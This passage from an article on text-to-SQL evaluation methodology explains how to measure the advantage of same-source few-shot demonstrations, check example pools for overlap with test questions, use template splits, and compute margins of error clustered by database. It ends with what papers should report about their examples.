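| 10 from Y, other databases | 75 | 61 |
| 10 about the test database | 83 | 68 |

The same-source advantage is the difference between two scores in the same column, which is 80 − 75 = 5 points on X and 61 − 58 = 3 points on Y. A paper that used only demonstrations from X would report a drop from 80 to 58, or 22 points. The source of the demonstrations explains only 3 of those points, though readers might attribute the whole drop to it. The other 19 (80 − 61) remain when each benchmark has its own demonstrations, so they reflect how much harder Y is.

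The row without demonstrations shows a similar difference in difficulty, 17 points. Compared with that row, foreign demonstrations raised accuracy by 3 points on both benchmarks, so they did no harm here. Demonstrations about the test database add a further 3 points on X and 7 on Y, which is the benefit of knowing that database.

These subtractions work only if nothing but the source changes between runs. The model version, the instructions, the description of the test database, the number of demonstrations and the method of choosing them should be identical in every run. A test question should come with BIRD's hints in all runs or in none. The two pools should also be the same size, because a retriever finds closer matches in a larger pool.

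Prompt length is harder to control because some benchmarks have much larger schemas than others. Chang and Fosler-Lussier found that length had a considerable effect on Codex when the demonstrations came from other databases. They limited the demonstrations to the 130 databases whose descriptions took up fewer than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tester could pick databases with descriptions of similar length from both pools.

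In tests of agents, the software around the model has to stay fixed too, and the model must be able to use it. *HarnessSQL* (2026) reports that OmniSQL-32B, a model trained to write SQL directly, solved 14.8% of the SQLite tasks in Spider 2.0 with its own prompt format, but only 1.5% when it had to use unfamiliar interactive tools.

A small benchmark's own questions can serve as examples for the same-database condition. Chang and Fosler-Lussier hold out one test question at a time and draw examples from the other questions about that database. Chu, Wang and Qin (2024), in *Leveraging Prior Experience*, instead add examples to the pool while testing on BIRD. After the model answers a question, the system compares the model's query with the reference and stores the case for later questions. Across three models, scores averaged 4.96 points higher with this pool than with 1,000 random examples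 from BIRD's training set.

That gain is only a rough estimate of how much same-database examples help. The growing pool started empty, which lowered the score, but it could also contain near copies of later questions. It also included examples about other test databases. Holding out one question at a time avoids starting with an empty pool and makes near copies easier to filter out.

### Checks on the example pool

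Overlap between a pool and the test questions can look like a same-source advantage. Four checks cover the main kinds:

- **Shared databases.** Compare a hash of each database file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Then compare table and column names, because even a slightly edited copy has a different hash.
- **Shared SQL templates.** Replace names and values in the queries with placeholders, and look for queries that become identical.
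- **Near-duplicate questions.** Compare questions by the words they share and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Then read the closest pairs.
- **Common ancestry.** Find out where each benchmark's questions and databases came from.

Shared sources are easy to miss because related benchmarks often have different names. SParC, CoSQL and nvBench, for example, all use Spider's databases. Spider itself includes 1,659 examples from six earlier datasets, among them GeoQuery and Scholar, according to *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020). So a test on GeoQuery with Spider demonstrations might show the model examples about the test database. Removing the older examples from Spider's full training set of 8,659 leaves 7,000, the size of the pool in Chang and Fosler-Lussier's comparison with KaggleDBQA.

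*HarnessSQL* includes a detailed audit that testers could copy. Its developers trained models on synthetic tasks about 30 databases and tested them on 135 official Spider 2.0 tasks about the same databases. The hashes confirmed that all 30 files were identical, so this was a same-database test by design. The audit then looked for copied tasks:

| Comparison with synthetic tasks on the same database | Result |
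|---|---|
| Identical questions | None |
| Share of words in common with the closest task | Median 10%, maximum 19% |
| Embedding similarity to the closest task (1 = same direction) | Median 0.50, maximum 0.71 |
| Identical query results | None in about 14,000 pairs |

Comparing query results can also expose a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. It works less well on simple benchmarks, where many unrelated questions have the same answer, such as 2. It also misses questions built from the same template, since changing the year in a query usually changes the result. The audit could not compare SQL directly because the Spider 2.0 tasks come with accepted results rather than reference queries. The word overlap may be low partly because the synthetic instructions are longer.

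### The template split

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to keep the same query from appearing in both the training and test data. They replace specific values in each query, such as a city or a course number, with variables. They then group the queries that have become identical and put each group, with all its questions, in only one of the training, development and test sets.

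The neural networks of the time did much worse with the new split. On questions about university courses, a network that could copy words from the question scored 70% with the usual split by question and 0% with the new one. On GeoQuery, its score fell from 71% to 20%. On a dataset about academic publications, its score fell only from 81% to 74%, because nearly every question there had its own query, which made the two splits similar.

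How strict the split is depends on what the placeholders replace. For the question about older faculty members, two versions would be:

| Replaced | Template |
|---|---|
| Values only | `SELECT name FROM Faculty WHERE age > NUMBER` |
| Values and names | `SELECT COLUMN FROM TABLE WHERE COLUMN > NUMBER` |

Replacing the values in queries is enough to find repeated queries within one database. Across databases, the resulting templates would hardly ever match because the tables have different names. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) therefore masks the names too. In *Grounded Adaptation for Zero-shot Executable Semantic Parsing*, Zhong, Lewis and colleagues (2020) also remove the joins, so a query on one table can share a template with a query on three tables.

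In a few-shot test, the tester can instead keep all the test questions and filter both pools for each one, as Chang and Fosler-Lussier did with their same-database examples. The crossed design is worth running with and without this filter, because the unfiltered same-source advantage includes the benefit of finding a ready-made query pattern. Any advantage that remains after filtering has to come from other habits, such as wording or the choice of columns.

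The filtered pools may still differ in how closely their queries resemble the test queries. *DCG-SQL* (2025) measures this with the tree edit distance between the SQL of the demonstrations and the reference query. If one pool has a much smaller average distance, some of its advantage may come from that similarity.

Besides introducing new templates, a template split can make a test harder by leaving some query elements out of the training data. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), the language model T5-Base scored 53.9% on the Spider questions whose queries contained an element it had never seen in training, and 61.6% on the rest. A filtered few-shot prompt may likewise lack any example of a rare SQL keyword, so testers should compare example sources using the same filter rather than comparing filtered scores with unfiltered ones.

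### Rewording and renaming, with and without demonstrations

The crossed design measures the advantage but does not explain it. To find out whether it depends on a benchmark's wording, the tester can reword the test questions and repeat the runs. These figures for benchmark X are again invented:

| Demonstrations (invented results) | Original questions | Reworded questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
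| None | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| From X | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| From Y | 75 | 68 | 7 |

With X's own demonstrations, accuracy falls by 10 points, but it falls by 8 without any. The more informative comparison is between the sources. If X′ stands for the reworded questions, then

[A(X,X) − A(Y,X)] − [A(X,X′) − A(Y,X′)] = 5 − 2 = 3.

Three of the five points of same-source advantage depended on the original wording. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. It is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the chance errors of four scores instead of two.

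Every run should use the same reworded questions. As with Dr.Spider, the people rewording them should see only a description of the database, and someone else should check that the meaning is unchanged. Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest going beyond rewording and generating new question–query pairs, which would help to detect memorised answers.

A column-renaming test can go in the same table. It changes the column names in the test schema and the reference queries. Demonstrations about other databases can stay as they are. Demonstrations about the test database should be run twice, once with the old column names and once with the new ones. The nvBench-Rob experiments did not include a run with the new names in the demonstrations.

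### How precise the scores are

Benchmark scores are less precise than the number of questions suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If n questions are independent and a model gets a share p of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Questions about one database are not independent. A cryptic column name can spoil many answers at once, and a tidy schema can make a whole group easy. Let m be the number of questions per database and ρ the correlation between the results of two questions about the same database. The variance then grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so n questions are worth only

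n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions on 20 databases, or 51.7 per database. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 50.7 × 0.05 = 3.5, and the set counts as about 290 independent questions. At 80% accuracy, the margin is ±4.6 points. KaggleDBQA has 272 questions on eight databases, which count as about 103. At 53% accuracy, close to Codex's best score with Spider examples, the margin is ±9.7 points.

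The result depends heavily on ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Spider, at 80% | KaggleDBQA, at 53% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.4 | ±5.9 |
| 0.02 | ±3.5 | ±7.6 |
| 0.05 | ±4.6 | ±9.7 |
| 0.10 | ±6.0 | ±12.3 |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value could be higher. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on a test that gives each mathematics question in ten languages. Those ratios correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.5 and 0.3. Questions about one database are probably less alike than translations of one question. A tester who has the individual results can calculate the clustered error directly instead of assuming a correlation.

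Writing more questions about the same databases helps only up to a point, and adding new databases provides much more information. If ρ is 0.05, a database counts as at most 1/0.05 = 20 independent questions, no matter how many questions it has. KaggleDBQA's eight databases could therefore count as at most 160 independent questions.

Fortunately, the same-source advantage is a difference between two runs on the same questions, and this can be measured more precisely than either score. Suppose benchmark X is as large as Spider's development set. Its invented 5-point advantage is then 52 questions. Perhaps the model got 91 questions right only with X's demonstrations and 39 right only with Y's, and the others came out the same. Writing b for 91 and c for 39, the standard error of the difference is

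√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.1 points.

With the same allowance for related questions, the margin is ±4.0 points, so an advantage of 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give a margin of ±6.8 points, which is too wide to rule out chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing the results and averaging out the randomness in the model's answers can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

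A tester can also estimate the margin by resampling databases:

1. Draw 20 databases at random from the 20 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the questions about the drawn databases, with the results of both runs, and calculate the difference in accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

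Resampling whole databases keeps related questions together, including all versions of a question in a rewording test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases to keep those versions together. With only eight databases, the intervals tend to be too narrow, so the tester should also show the difference for each database. The Python library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons.

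Scores can still vary because the demonstrations are drawn at random, so the tester should repeat the draw for each condition. They can also vary because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller recommends averaging several answers per question and advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) just to get steadier scores, because this can change the accuracy itself.

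*A Calibrated Instrument* also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Here, a tester can run X's demonstrations twice with different random draws. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a 5-point same-source advantage is unconvincing. The paper also fixes in advance which differences are too small to matter. A tester who set that threshold at 2 points could report that the source makes no practical difference only if the whole interval lay between −2 and +2.

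### When the second source has no labels

Many companies have databases and user questions but no reference queries. They can still run the same questions once with demonstrations from each of two benchmarks and compare what the generated queries return. If two queries return the same result, execution accuracy counts both as right or both as wrong. So if the results agree on 94% of the questions, the choice between the two sources can't change accuracy by more than 6 points. An SQL expert then has to check only the remaining 6% to find out which source works better.

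This is not enough to measure the same-source advantage, because that also requires examples from the company's own data. A small pool of examples would be enough. If experts write ten for each of several databases, the tester can use the examples from one database as demonstrations for questions about the others.

*An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FusionSQL, which attempts to estimate a trained model's accuracy on new data without any labels for that data. It compares the model's embeddings of its training data with those of the new questions and schemas, measuring how far the average and spread have moved, how many of the new items are unusual relative to the training data, and how much the overall shape of the distribution has changed. A small neural network, trained on 30,000 samples of synthetic questions for which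 the true accuracy was known, then predicts accuracy from these measurements.

The table shows the average error of the predictions, in percentage points. The judge, GPT-5, compares or assesses answers without access to the reference query.

| Training data → new data | FusionSQL | FusionSQL, unfamiliar models | Better GPT-5 judge, unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SParC → CoSQL | 2.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
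| Spider → BIRD | 4.2 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| WikiSQL → Spider 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11.9 |

A company can tell from accuracy predictions with an error of 4 points that a model with 80% accuracy on Spider will do much worse on the company's own data, but that error is too large to detect a same-source advantage of a few points. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy was also only moderate, at 0.53 to 0.70.

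FusionSQL has other limits for this purpose. Pham and colleagues tested it when the dataset changed after training, not when the demonstrations in a prompt changed. It needs the model's internal embeddings, which commercial providers often don't release, and a sample of the model's training data. Its synthetic questions also use tables from KaggleDBQA, so KaggleDBQA would not be an independent test of it.

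### What to report about the examples

A paper with a few-shot score should give readers enough information to judge how close the examples were to the test:

- the benchmark, version and split that supplied the example pool, and the size of the pool
- the number of demonstrations, how the system chose them, and how many random draws the score averages
- whether a demonstration could concern the test database or share the test question's SQL template
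- the checks for overlap, with the thresholds and the number of examples removed
- any hints, column descriptions or sample values in the prompt
- the score without demonstrations and, where possible, with demonstrations from another benchmark
- the number of databases as well as questions, and a margin of error that allows for related questions
- the scoring method and any known errors in the reference answers

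The run without demonstrations is the easiest one on this list to add because it needs no second pool of examples. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters (here, databases) next to the number of questions.

A single-source score is still useful. Developers can use it to compare two versions of a system, as long as both draw on the same pool, and to catch updates that break something. Researchers can use it to compare models on one benchmark, although the ranking may change with other examples. It also suits a company whose examples and future questions will come from the same source, such as an analytics team that saves its corrected queries and keeps asking about the same databases. For a new customer's database, a test with examples from a different source is more relevant.
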